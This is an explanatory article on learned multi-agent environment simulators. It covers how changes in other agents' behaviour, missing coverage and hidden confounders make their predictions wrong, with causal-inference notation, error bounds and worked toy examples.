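# Learned environment simulators when other agents change their behaviour, and the causal account of the problem

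## Learned simulators, other agents and the causal terms needed

A learned environment simulator, or world model, is a machine-learning model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Engineers train these models on recordings, such as driving logs, game replays and robot trials, and then use them where real trials would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Most environments worth simulating contain several decision-makers, such as drivers, players or robots. The recordings show how they usually behave, and a simulator that learns their habits along with the physics can make wrong predictions once one of them behaves differently. Causal inference offers one way to analyse this problem. It is the part of statistics that studies what happens when somebody sets a variable, as opposed to what tends to occur alongside it.

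The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and sometimes even action policies. Here it means a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, the narrow sense that the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats as standard.

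### Training and use

The training data are transitions. Each is a triple (s, a, s′): the state at one moment, the action, and the state at the next moment. For every triple in the log the model receives s and a and returns a probability distribution over next states, p_θ(s′ | s, a), where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training shifts θ so that the state that really followed gets a higher probability. Over N recorded transitions, the procedure minimises

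L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a).

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the training objective is lowest when the model matches the true conditional distribution in the recordings, that is, how often each s′ followed each pair (s, a). Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, states that the match holds only for inputs that the recording process produces with nonzero probability. For other inputs, the training objective doesn't constrain the model. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that simulators that return a single next state instead of a distribution can blur uncertain futures. If a ball bounces left half the time and right half the time, the single guess with the lowest average squared error is straight ahead, even though the ball never goes there.

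To simulate more than one step, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. *SWAM* (2026), a simulator of a four-player 3D game, works this way. Its state lists each player's position, velocity and two viewing angles, plus whether the player is dead and whether the player is touching the ground. Twenty times per simulated second, the model takes the last 40 frames and the players' next actions, predicts every player's next state, and adds that prediction to the frames it uses for the following step. Hand-written rules for key presses, gravity and jumps give a first estimate of the motion, which a neural network learns to correct.

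Rollouts are harder to predict than single steps because errors accumulate. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "simulator" for models whose rollouts stay coherent over many steps, obey the rules of their domain, and change in a sensible direction when someone edits an action. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, for example by producing smooth futures that hardly depend on the actions.

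People use learned simulators for planning, training policies and testing. A planner tries several action sequences inside the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can use the model to improve an agent's behaviour by trial and error. A developer can test a finished controller in the model before using it on a real road. Each use involves predicting the results of actions that the recorded agents may not have chosen in the same situation, so good average accuracy on the recordings is not enough to show that the model is suitable. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) make the same point about video simulators in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*. They write that a simulator that generates plausible footage but responds wrongly to interventions may be adequate for predicting video but is inadequate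 for planning and control.

### Several agents and two kinds of model

The state of an environment is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars at a junction. Agents often see only part of the state. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses actions. Zhu's general form of a policy maps the agent's task and its history of observations and actions to a probability for each action. If the agent sees the whole state of a familiar environment, the policy can depend on the state and the task alone.

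With n agents acting at once, the joint action (a1, …, an) collects what all of them do at one time step. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, use the standard formal setting, the Markov game, in which the next state depends on the current state and the joint action. The physical dynamics are the rule

T(s′ | s, a1, …, an),

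the probability of each next state given the current state and everybody's action. "Physical" is a loose word here, since the rules of a board game count too. The agents' reasons do not appear in T. A shove moves a box equally far whether the robot meant to help or to obstruct.

A joint-action model tries to learn T directly and therefore needs every agent's action as input. A one-agent model receives only one agent's action, say a1, and everyone else becomes part of the scenery. With two agents, the distribution that it learns is

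P(s′ | s, a1) = Σ T(s′ | s, a1, a2) · P(a2 | s, a1),

where the sum runs over the second agent's possible actions. The first factor is physics. The second is how often the other agent chose each action in the recordings, given the state and what the first agent did. Cavolowsky (2025), in *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems*, describes single-agent world models in much these terms: they turn the effects of other agents into randomness, or into an environment that seems to drift over time.

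Both kinds exist at scale. Hu and colleagues report that the World and Human Action Model, a simulator of a four-against-four video game, takes one player's controls as input and treats the other players as part of the environment. Their own model, MIRA, simulates four-player matches of Rocket League, a football game played with cars, and takes all four players' controls. They trained it on 10,000 hours of play between software bots. *Solaris* (2026) does something similar for multiplayer Minecraft. *MA-JEPA* (2026) also takes the joint action, but it predicts a compressed version of each agent's next observation separately, rather than the whole scene from one viewpoint.

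Hu and colleagues found that their multiplayer models substantially outperform single-player counterparts. The comparison does not isolate the value of knowing the other players' actions, because the multiplayer models also receive those players' camera views. The extra inputs can also introduce errors, such as attributing a change to the wrong player, ignoring one player's controls, or failing to separate the effects of several players.

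The simulator in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a middle case. It works from one agent's information but includes a component that infers the teammates' actions from that agent's own history. It represents the other agents explicitly, but it infers their actions from past behaviour, so it still relies on their habits, as the one-agent model does.

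### A change of policy and a change of environment

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is used on. For example, a driving simulator might be trained on one city's summer traffic. If drivers later stop letting others merge, their policies have changed but the physical dynamics have not. This is a deviation, which is behaviour by another agent that differs from its behaviour in the training data. Frozen roads would instead change the physical dynamics, even if every driver followed the same policy as before.

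Lowe and colleagues express the difference in a line of algebra. Write π1, …, πn for the agents' policies. Then

P(s′ | s, a1, …, an, π1, …, πn) = P(s′ | s, a1, …, an).

Given the current state and every agent's action, the agents' policies carry no further information about the next state, so replacing the policies doesn't change the next state's distribution. If the other agents' actions are left out of the conditioning, the equality generally fails.

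A fixed environment can appear to change from one agent's point of view, which researchers call non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) distinguishes the objective environment, which may stay the same, from each agent's "perspective environment", which changes whenever another agent updates its policy. Other agents cause this problem only when their policies change. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), single-agent learning methods suffice if the opponents keep to a fixed policy, even a random one.

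The two kinds of change are easy to separate in the algebra but harder to separate in practice. New policies can take agents into states that rarely appear in the recordings, where even a joint-action model has had little data to learn from. Moving a wall may leave the laws of motion unchanged but still put agents at coordinates absent from the data. When a simulator fails in a new setting, one therefore has to identify exactly what changed.

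### The causal vocabulary

In a structural causal model, each variable is the output of an equation whose inputs are the variable's direct causes and some unrecorded influences. For instance, the temperature of a cup of tea after ten minutes is a function of its starting temperature, the temperature of the room and unmeasured draughts. The equation has a direction, from causes to effect. Heating the room leaves the tea warmer, but pouring hot water into the tea barely warms the room.

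A causal graph shows only direct influences, each drawn as an arrow. If snow delays a train and the delay makes a passenger miss a meeting, the graph is snow → late train → missed meeting. If the snow affects the meeting only through the train, no arrow runs directly from the snow to the missed meeting. The absence of that arrow implies that, once we know how late the train was, learning about the snow tells us nothing more about whether the passenger missed the meeting.

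A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither causes the other. For example, rain leads more people to carry umbrellas and also slows traffic, so umbrella use correlates with slow traffic without causing it.

The notation do(a) denotes an intervention, in which someone sets a variable from outside rather than observing its value. A low barometer reading is good evidence of a coming storm, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down with a finger does not change the chance of a storm, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is the usual rate of storms. For an agent, do(a) means that something outside its ordinary decision process fixes its action at a.

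Identification is the step of showing that data gathered by watching can answer a question about intervening, under stated assumptions. Suppose that a school wants to know what tutoring does to exam results, and that pupils with poor marks sign up more often. Comparing tutored with untutored pupils will then make tutoring look worse than it is. If last year's mark, m, is the only thing that influences both signing up and this year's result, the school can compare pupils who had the same mark and average over the marks of the whole school:

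P(result | do(tutoring)) = Σ P(result | tutoring, m) · P(m).

Every term on the right-hand side of the formula comes from ordinary records, so the effect is identified. If ambitious parents push their children into tutoring and also help them at home, and nobody recorded ambition, the formula still produces a number, but that number no longer measures the effect of tutoring.

Coverage, which statisticians also call positivity, requires that every case of interest occur in the data with non-zero probability. A shop that has never opened on a Sunday cannot estimate its Sunday sales from its records. With several agents, every relevant state must occur together with every relevant joint action, and the number of joint actions grows quickly. If each agent has five possible actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have almost ten million.

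Yu lists coverage, consistency and exchangeability as the three conditions under which what follows an observed action equals what would follow if somebody set that action. Consistency means that an action's recorded outcome is the one that setting the action would have produced. Exchangeability means that, among cases with the same recorded history, the choice of action is independent of the outcomes that each possible action would have produced. The tutoring example with the ambitious parents violates exchangeability.

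The most direct application of this vocabulary to simulators with several agents is a single-author preprint. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, writes the environment as a structural causal model with, apart from rewards, two sorts of equation:

s′ = f(s, a1, …, an, u)

ai = gi(s, zi) for each agent i.

Here u is noise in the environment, such as friction or jitter, and zi is agent i's intent, an unrecorded goal or plan. Averaging f over the noise gives the physical dynamics T. Intent enters only through the second equation, and because agents may share a plan, it can confound their actions. Ghosh uses this model and further assumptions to derive a theorem about when recordings identify the effect of one agent's action. Ghosh assumes that intent does not enter the first equation and that u is independent of the intents. That independence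 would fail if a robot slowed down because it sensed a slippery floor and the log recorded neither the floor nor the sensing.

### Two robots at a door

A small invented example illustrates these terms. Two robots stand before a heavy, closed door. At each time step, each robot either pushes or waits. The physical dynamics are as follows.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Probability that the door opens |
|---|---|---|
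| pushes | pushes | 0.9 |
| pushes | waits | 0.1 |
| waits | pushes | 0.1 |
| waits | waits | 0.1 |

The latch is loose, so the door sometimes opens when nobody touches it. In the recordings, the two robots tend to push together and wait together because they follow a shared plan. The recordings contain the door's state and the robots' actions, but not the plan. In the causal graph, arrows run from the plan to each robot's action and from each action to the door. No arrow joins the two actions, and none runs directly from the plan to the door.

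A joint-action model of this door receives both robots' actions, and a one-agent model receives only Robot 1's. If Robot 2 later stops pushing, perhaps because a different program now controls it, that is a deviation, and all four numbers in the table are still correct. If the hinge rusted and the 0.9 fell to 0.5, the environment would have changed, and both models would have been trained on data from before the change.

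## How a change in other agents' behaviour makes predictions wrong

When agents stop behaving as they did in the recordings, a learned simulator can fail for three reasons. It may have averaged over the other agents' earlier behaviour. It may lack data on the states or joint actions that now occur. Or a hidden common cause may have linked the agents' actions in the recordings, so that one agent's action carried information about what the others were doing. These problems need different repairs. For example, logging every agent's action fixes the averaging but provides no data on joint actions the agents never took.

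### Averaging over old habits

Take the two robots at the door again, this time without a shared plan. Robot 2 pushes in 80% of the recorded time steps, whatever Robot 1 does. The one-agent model then learns

P(door opens | Robot 1 pushes) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The number is right for as long as Robot 2 keeps its habit. Suppose that new software makes Robot 2 push only 10% of the time. The true probability becomes

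0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The door itself has not changed, so a joint-action model that had learned the four probabilities in the table would still be right. Ten times as many recordings from the old period would only bring the one-agent model's estimate closer to 0.74.

The general case has the same form. Write a−i for the actions of everyone except agent i, π_old for the others' joint policy in the recordings and π_new for their policy now. A one-agent model that fitted its data perfectly is off by

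Σ T(s′ | s, ai, a−i) · [π_new(a−i | s) − π_old(a−i | s)],

where the sum runs over the others' possible actions. The error vanishes wherever the others' actions make no difference to the next state. If Robot 1 waits, the door opens with probability 0.1 whatever Robot 2 does, so the same model is exactly right about waiting and badly wrong about pushing. The error also can't exceed the change in the others' behaviour, if total variation distance measures both. That distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Robot 2's policy moved by 0.7 and the prediction for pushing is out by 0.56.

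Whether an error of 0.56 matters depends on the decision. If pushing has no penalty, Robot 1 should push in either case, since 0.74 and 0.18 are both greater than 0.1. If an open door is worth 1 and a push has a penalty of 0.2, the model's estimate of the value of pushing is 0.54 but the true value is −0.02, so Robot 1 keeps pushing when it should wait.

Jiang and Lu (2021), in *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the difference between the recorded and the current transition probabilities "transition bias". They study agents that each learn from a private log that leaves out the other agents' actions, as might happen with vehicles from competing companies. In their example game, two agents each choose once and share the payoff. The percentages show how often each agent chose each action in the logs.

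| | Agent 2: action 1 (40%) | Agent 2: action 2 (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 (80%) | 1 | 5 |
| Agent 1: action 2 (20%) | 6 | 1 |

From its own log, Agent 1 estimates a payoff of 3.4 for action 1 and 3.0 for action 2. Agent 2 estimates 2.0 for action 1 and 4.2 for action 2. Agent 1 therefore settles on action 1 and Agent 2 on action 2, which gives them a payoff of 5 when they could have had 6. Both sets of estimates are accurate for the partner's old behaviour. Neither agent can improve the payoff by switching alone, because that would reduce it to 1.

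Pooling the logs would not help here, because the agents' datasets come from separate runs and there is no record of joint actions to reconstruct. Jiang and Lu instead adjust the transition probabilities in two ways. First, they raise the probability of good outcomes, because the other agents are also learning and will probably improve. Second, they even out the differences between the agents' datasets. If we treat the game's payoffs as the values of the next states, the first adjustment alone moves Agent 1 to action 2 and leaves Agent 2 on action 2, for a payoff of 1. With both adjustments, the agents reach the payoff of 6. However, the first adjustment relies on a guess about π_new that suits teammates training for the same goal but would be a bad guess about an opponent, or about Robot 2 after its update.

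The more agents there are, the harder it is to tell what effect each one has. *Look Back* (2026) demonstrates this with a multi-agent bandit, a task with one decision and an immediate reward. Each agent sees only its own situation and action, but its reward depends on every agent's choices, so a high or low reward may be due to the others. An ordinary world model has to predict the others' contributions. *Look Back* proposes a counterfactual model, which takes the contributions that actually occurred as given and predicts only what would have changed if this agent had acted differently. This helps an agent learn from its past, but an agent planning ahead still needs to estimate what the others will do.

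### States and joint actions missing from the data

Suppose now that Robot 2 pushed in every recorded step. A joint-action model's training data then includes many cases in which both robots push and many in which only Robot 2 does, but none in which Robot 2 waits. When Robot 2 starts waiting, the model receives the correct input but has no relevant training examples on which to base its prediction.

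The prediction depends on the type of model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest type, a table that counts how often each next state followed each state and action. For a state and action with no observations, the table gives every next state the same probability. At the door, it gives "opens" a probability of 0.5, when the true probability is 0.1. A neural network also returns a number, which depends on how it happens to interpolate between other examples, and an ordinary network gives no warning that the number may be unreliable.

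Skilled demonstrators widen the gap because they act consistently. *AnyGoal* (2026) works through the algebra for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, a = π_E(s). In each state s, training then constrains the model's prediction only for the action π_E(s). A model that ignored its action input could fit such recordings perfectly, because the state already determines the action. *AnyGoal* therefore tests models on new pairings of familiar states and familiar actions. If actions affect the next state at all, a model that ignores them must get some of these pairings wrong.

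Coverage is even harder to achieve with several agents. *Diffusion-based Episodes Augmentation for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as a difficulty of learning from multi-agent recordings, separate from the other agents' changing strategies. Actions that are common individually can be rare in combination. If each of five drivers independently brakes in 5% of time steps, all five brake together about once in 3.2 million steps. Real drivers don't brake independently, so some joint actions are much more common than independence would predict, and others are even rarer.

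The training data can also be missing relevant states. If two robots always open the door promptly, there are no recordings of what happens after a long wait in front of it. A joint-action model's training data may include every joint action somewhere and still lack the state that the agents reach after a deviation.

A related difficulty arises when the model is too small for its environment. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable*, point out that a model with enough capacity can fit the true dynamics, which are the best model for every policy. A smaller model has to be inaccurate somewhere, and training leaves the errors in situations the recorded agents seldom reached. Their example is a two-legged robot recorded walking, running and jumping. Their remedy is to summarise the agent's recent behaviour in a vector and feed it to the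 model, which then adjusts its predictions to the current kind of movement. They tested it with one agent at a time. The remedy is consistent with the principle that policies carry no information about the next state once the state and all actions are known, because that principle concerns the true dynamics, while the vector helps an imperfect model to be more accurate for the behaviour it is currently predicting.

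The direct remedy for missing data is to collect it. R-MAX, an older algorithm that Luo and colleagues describe, assigns the maximum reward to every state-action pair it has visited fewer than K times, so that a planner seeks out those pairs until each has been visited K times. This only partly works when there are other agents, because an algorithm that controls Robot 1 can make it try any action but can't make Robot 2 wait. Somebody has to vary the other agents' actions too, for example by mixing random actions into the demonstrations.

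### A hidden common cause

The shared, unrecorded plan in the original door example causes a different kind of failure. When Robot 1 pushes, Robot 2 is probably pushing too, so a one-agent model attributes the effect of both pushes to Robot 1. If an engineer then makes Robot 1 push at a time the engineer chooses, Robot 1's push no longer indicates whether Robot 2 is pushing. The prediction fails even though Robot 2 follows the same policy as in the recordings. More recordings made under the same plan wouldn't remove the error, because it comes from treating an observed push as if it were set from outside.

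### How one-step errors grow in rollouts

In a rollout, each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so errors can accumulate. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track this error using the overlap between the true and simulated state distributions, which is the share of probability on which the two agree. If each one-step prediction misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability, the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε)^t. For ε = 0.01, the overlap is at least about 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred.

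These figures describe the worst case, and errors can also shrink over successive steps. If the door stays open once it has opened and Robot 1 pushes at every step, the one-agent model learned before the behaviour change gives a probability of 0.74 that the door is open after one step, when the true probability is 0.18. After three steps the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.45, and after ten they are almost 1 and 0.86. They converge because the door eventually opens in both cases. However, the simulated door opens after 1.4 steps on average and the real one after 5.6, which matters if something is due to come through it.

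The simulation lemma turns one-step errors into a bound on predicted returns. A policy's return is the sum of its future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. If each reward lies between 0 and Rmax, the return can't exceed Rmax/(1 − γ). Let V be a policy's expected return in the real environment and V̂ its expected return in the simulator, with the reward rule known. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the true and the predicted next-state distributions in any state. Then

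|V − V̂| ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · ε · Rmax.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because it enters the bound twice. A wrong step puts at most ε of the probability on the wrong states, and being in a wrong state can reduce the discounted reward from then on by at most Rmax/(1 − γ). This error can recur at every step of the rollout, which brings in the second 1/(1 − γ). The table shows the lemma's bound when ε is 0.01, alongside a sharper bound that Lobel and Parr proved.

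| γ | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 Rmax | 0.9 Rmax | 0.83 Rmax |
| 0.99 | 100 Rmax | 99 Rmax | 49.7 Rmax |
| 0.999 | 1,000 Rmax | 9,990 Rmax | 909 Rmax |

At γ = 0.9 the lemma is informative. At 0.99 it rules out almost nothing, and at 0.999 it allows an error ten times as large as the return could possibly be. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the standard proof, which lets the same probability go astray again and again until more than all of it is in the wrong place. Their own bound,

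|V − V̂| ≤ Rmax · [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))],

avoids the double counting, and no better one is possible from the same information. They show this with a two-state example. In the real environment, an agent stays for ever in a state that pays 1 per step. In the simulator, it slips with probability ε at each step into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the simulator predicts a return of about 50 where the true return is 100. So the proof accounts for part of the alarming growth, but a constant 1% error really can halve a long-run prediction. For a policy optimised inside the simulator, the loss compared with the best real policy can be up to twice the bound.

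The lemma applies to a change in other agents' behaviour. If a one-agent model was perfect before the change, its ε afterwards is at most the total variation distance between the others' old and new policies. The rows of the table therefore cover other agents who act differently in at most one step out of a hundred. Robot 2's change of habit has ε = 0.56, which is far too large for the bound to be useful. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 50 Rmax, but the return can't exceed 10 Rmax.

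A bound on returns doesn't determine which action a planner will choose. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a two-step task in which two actions have almost equal true values, so an arbitrarily small one-step error reverses their ranking. It also constructs a task in which the simulator is as wrong as possible about the state after the first action, but every policy keeps its correct value because the reward depends only on that action. One-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a simulator's usefulness without knowing which comparisons the planner has to make.

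### Bounds that include the change of policy

The ε in the simulation lemma is the model's maximum error over all states and actions, and Luo and colleagues note that a low maximum is hard to achieve or even assess in practice. Training instead measures the average error on the situations that the recorded agents produced. To connect the two errors, theorists added a term for the distance between the recorded policy and the new one.

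Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved a bound of this type for a single agent. Let ε_m be the model's average one-step error on the recorded policy and ε_π the largest change in the policy, both as total variation distances. The true return is then at least the simulated return minus

2γ·Rmax·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4·Rmax·ε_π/(1 − γ).

If both errors are 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 5.8 Rmax out of a possible 10 Rmax. The paper also considers short rollouts that branch off from recorded states. Taken literally, the bound for these implies that the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all.

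Janner and colleagues suspected that the theory was too pessimistic because it assumes nothing about how well a model generalises, so they tested it. They trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy, and recorded the model's error on each later policy without retraining it. The error rose as the policies moved away from the original one. It rose more slowly when the model had more training data, so the extra data had also improved its predictions for nearby policies. When the measured slope replaces the worst-case assumption, the bound can favour rollouts of nonzero length, provided that the model's error is low enough. Their algorithm therefore uses many short rollouts that start from real states. Luo and colleagues cite the quadratic growth of error as the reason such work keeps rollouts short, say under ten steps.

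Short rollouts limit how far an error can spread, but they don't correct the error itself. The door model's prediction of 0.74 is already wrong at the first step.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, arrived at a two-term bound in which the separate contributions are easier to see:

|V − V̂| ≤ √2·Rmax/(1 − γ)² · √ε_m + 2√2·Rmax/(1 − γ)² · √ε_π.

ε_m and ε_π are Kullback–Leibler divergences, another measure of how much two distributions differ, with zero meaning they are identical. The ε_m term reflects the model's inaccuracy on the recorded data, and the ε_π term the change of policy. Xu and colleagues showed that a different training method reduces the factor on the ε_m term from 1/(1 − γ)² to 1/(1 − γ). The method trains a second network to distinguish recorded transitions from simulated ones, and trains the simulator to produce transitions that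 this network mistakes for recorded ones. The factor on the ε_π term stays quadratic in 1/(1 − γ), which they call inevitable. Their experiments, in simulated environments, compared real and predicted returns only for the policy that had collected the data, so the results support the improvement in the ε_m term but don't test a changed policy.

The ε_π term makes the bound useless after even a small change in policy. At γ = 0.9, a divergence of 0.01 makes the term 28 Rmax, while the largest possible gap is 20 Rmax (rewards may be negative). A robot that pushes 86% of the time instead of 80% is already about that far from its old policy. Chen and colleagues object to the term for a different reason, that changing the model cannot reduce it. They prefer to bound the gap by the model's error on the situations that the new policy produces. That bound is tighter and shrinks when the model generalises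 better, but computing it requires data from the new policy.

All these results concern one agent in an environment with fixed dynamics. They also apply to a joint-action model if we treat the whole group as a single agent whose action is the joint action. The divergence is then between the group's old and new joint policies, so a deviation by any member counts towards it. The results can be misleading for a one-agent model. Robot 1 may follow exactly its old policy, which makes ε_π zero, and the model's error on the old recordings may be tiny. Both terms would then be close to zero even though the prediction for pushing is off by 0.56. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they assume a fixed environment and, from Robot 1's point of view, the environment has changed.

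### Recent measurements

Much of the new evidence on changed policies comes from robotics. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tested six robot simulators trained on expert demonstrations, using actions the robots could carry out but the experts had not chosen. All six did worse on these actions, and tests restricted to expert behaviour had missed the failures. The repair combined wider coverage of actions with training that aligned the predicted effects of actions with the real ones. It lowered the error and improved the robots' policies more than an expert-trained simulator did, both in simulation and on real robots. Because the repair had several parts, the result doesn't show how much the wider coverage contributed.

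The errors tend to make a policy look better than it is. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that the simulators it used as baselines often overestimated how well a policy would do, and that their rollouts looked plausible but failed to penalise poor actions. One would expect this from simulators trained on recordings in which most attempts succeed.

More variety in the training data usually helps, but the number of different policies in a dataset evidently matters less than whether their actions resemble the ones to be predicted. *From Word to World* (2025) studied language models that predict the next state of text-based environments. It found that predictions became less consistent when the acting agent's behaviour shifted, and that training on the behaviour of several agents gave better generalisation and steadier rollouts than training on one agent alone. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a robot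 simulator on data from a single policy that played with objects autonomously, then compared its predictions with reality for 18 other policies, using 20 real and 50 simulated trials for each. The predicted success rates tracked the real ones well. Data from humans playing with the same kind of robot gave the worst predictions, often blurry ones, and the suggested explanation is that the variety in the human data didn't match what the tested policies did.

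Most of this evidence concerns a single acting agent. Ghosh tested simulators of two to four agents in three small coordination tasks, under policies that were partly random, almost entirely random or adversarial. Under adversarial policies, training on data with more random actions reduced the error by up to two orders of magnitude. The models receive every agent's recorded actions, so averaging over old habits is unlikely to explain the larger errors with less varied data. Gaps in the data's coverage are a more natural explanation.

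*MetaMind* (2026) tests a case closer to an ordinary deviation. It took teams that had finished training on maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of cooperative combat tasks, and replaced one member with an agent from a different training run. After a little practice together, teams using its method, which infers the other agents' goals and beliefs from their actions, generalised on average 2.4 times as well as teams using MARIE, a competing method. The score measures team performance, which depends on the agents' policies as well as their predictions, so it doesn't show how much the simulators' own errors grew after the replacement.

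## Observing an action versus setting it

An action that an agent chose is evidence about the agent's reasons. If a driver brakes suddenly, a passenger looking at a phone can infer that something is probably in the road. If the passenger pulls the handbrake instead, the car also slows down, but the passenger learns nothing about the road.

This can be written as a difference in weights. Let h be a hidden cause that influences both the action a and the outcome y, and suppose that there is no other common cause. Then

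P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, h) · P(h | a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, h) · P(h),

where the sums run over the possible values of h. The first factor is what the action leads to in each set of circumstances, and it is the same in both lines. Observing the action changes how likely each set of circumstances is, while setting the action leaves those probabilities alone. The two lines agree if the action carries no information about h, or if h makes no difference to the outcome once the action is fixed. A simulator trained on recordings that omit h learns the top line, but someone who uses it to choose actions needs the bottom one.

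### A prize, a frog and an expert

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings include the expert's choice and the contents of the opened box, but not the expert's knowledge.

In these recordings every opened box contains the prize. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box 1, given that the expert opened box 1, is

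(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

A model trained on the recordings therefore predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct as long as the expert is choosing. Now let a program pick a box at random. Its choice has nothing to do with where the prize is, so the chance of finding it is

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

The model still predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box the program picks. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats an action it generated as evidence about the world. The same error occurs with an imperfect expert. If the expert opened the right box 80% of the time, the model would predict a prize with probability 0.8, but the true probability for a random choice would still be 1/2.

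Now suppose that the recordings do include the location of the prize. If it is in box 1, opening box 1 yields the prize and opening box 2 yields the frog, no matter who chose the box or why. Conditioning and intervening then give the same answer:

P(contents | location, choice) = P(contents | location, do(choice)).

The choice was informative about the contents only because it was informative about the location, which is now known. Averaging over the two locations gives 1/2 for a random choice, as it should.

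Recordings of a perfect expert contain no case in which the prize was in box 1 and the expert opened box 2. Ortega and colleagues build the result of that case into their model, but a model that had to learn it from recordings would need ones that include the 80% expert's mistakes.

The calculation also depends on knowing what causes what. If a conjuror waited until someone had chosen a box and then slipped the prize into it, the recordings would look exactly the same, with a prize in every opened box, but even a random choice would win every time. No amount of data of this kind can distinguish the conjuror from the expert, so one has to know whether the prize was placed before or after the choice.

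The mistake can reinforce itself in a longer interaction. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert who plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A program that didn't know which arm was best then played 20 rounds, sampling each pull from the model's prediction of what the expert would do.

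When the program treated its own pulls as if the expert had made them, every pull multiplied the odds that the pulled arm was the best one, against any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull paid nothing, that multiplied the odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so a losing pull still doubled them overall. In one of the three runs shown, the program pulled the same inferior arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. In another run it mostly pulled a different inferior arm, and in the third it found the best one. When the program treated its pulls as interventions, only the payouts changed the odds, and in all three runs it ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Six runs are too few to measure the effect well, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

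A program can learn to treat its actions correctly if an expert shows it, during training, what they would have done in each situation the program reaches. Learning from recordings alone is much harder, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues described it as an open problem. They stressed that more data would not solve it, because even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions and results would not show which hidden circumstances lay behind each sequence. Some assumption about those circumstances is therefore unavoidable. They also expected the effect to be negligible wherever the observations reveal the hidden variable, as they would if the boxes had glass lids.

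### Models that leave out what the policy used

In the box example, nobody recorded the hidden variable. The same problem can arise when a designer deliberately leaves out of the model something that the recorded policy could see. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) analysed this in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*. Partial models predict quantities such as future rewards without predicting every observation on the way, which makes them faster than models that generate a full image at every simulated step. MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari games by planning with a learned model, uses a partial model.

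Their toy problem, FuzzyBear, has two steps. An agent goes into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. It can then hug the bear or run away. Hugging a teddy bear is worth 1, hugging a grizzly is worth −0.5, and running away is worth 0. The partial model receives the two actions but not the type of bear.

Suppose that the recorded agent aims to hug every teddy bear and to run from every grizzly, but that random exploration makes it do the opposite one time in ten. Nine out of ten recorded hugs then involve a teddy bear, and the model's predicted reward for "go to the forest, then hug" is

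0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

An agent that decides in advance to hug whatever it meets will get an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. In a second version of the problem, the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. A planner that relies on the model goes to the forest because it expects 0.85 there. Staying at home is better, because even an agent that looks at the bear before acting averages only 0.5 in the forest.

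The model's prediction depends on the policy that produced the recordings. If the recorded agent had chosen at random between hugging and running, the model would have learned the correct 0.25. Rezende and colleagues consider this fix but reject it for complex environments, because an agent that ignores what it sees would need an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting states. They also give a medical example of the error, in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

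Their own fix uses the causal graph. The bear is a confounder, which appears in the graph as the path action ← bear → reward. This is a backdoor path, meaning that it starts with an arrow pointing into the action. Conditioning on a variable on the path can block it. That variable can be the bear itself or anything through which the bear's whole influence on the action passes.

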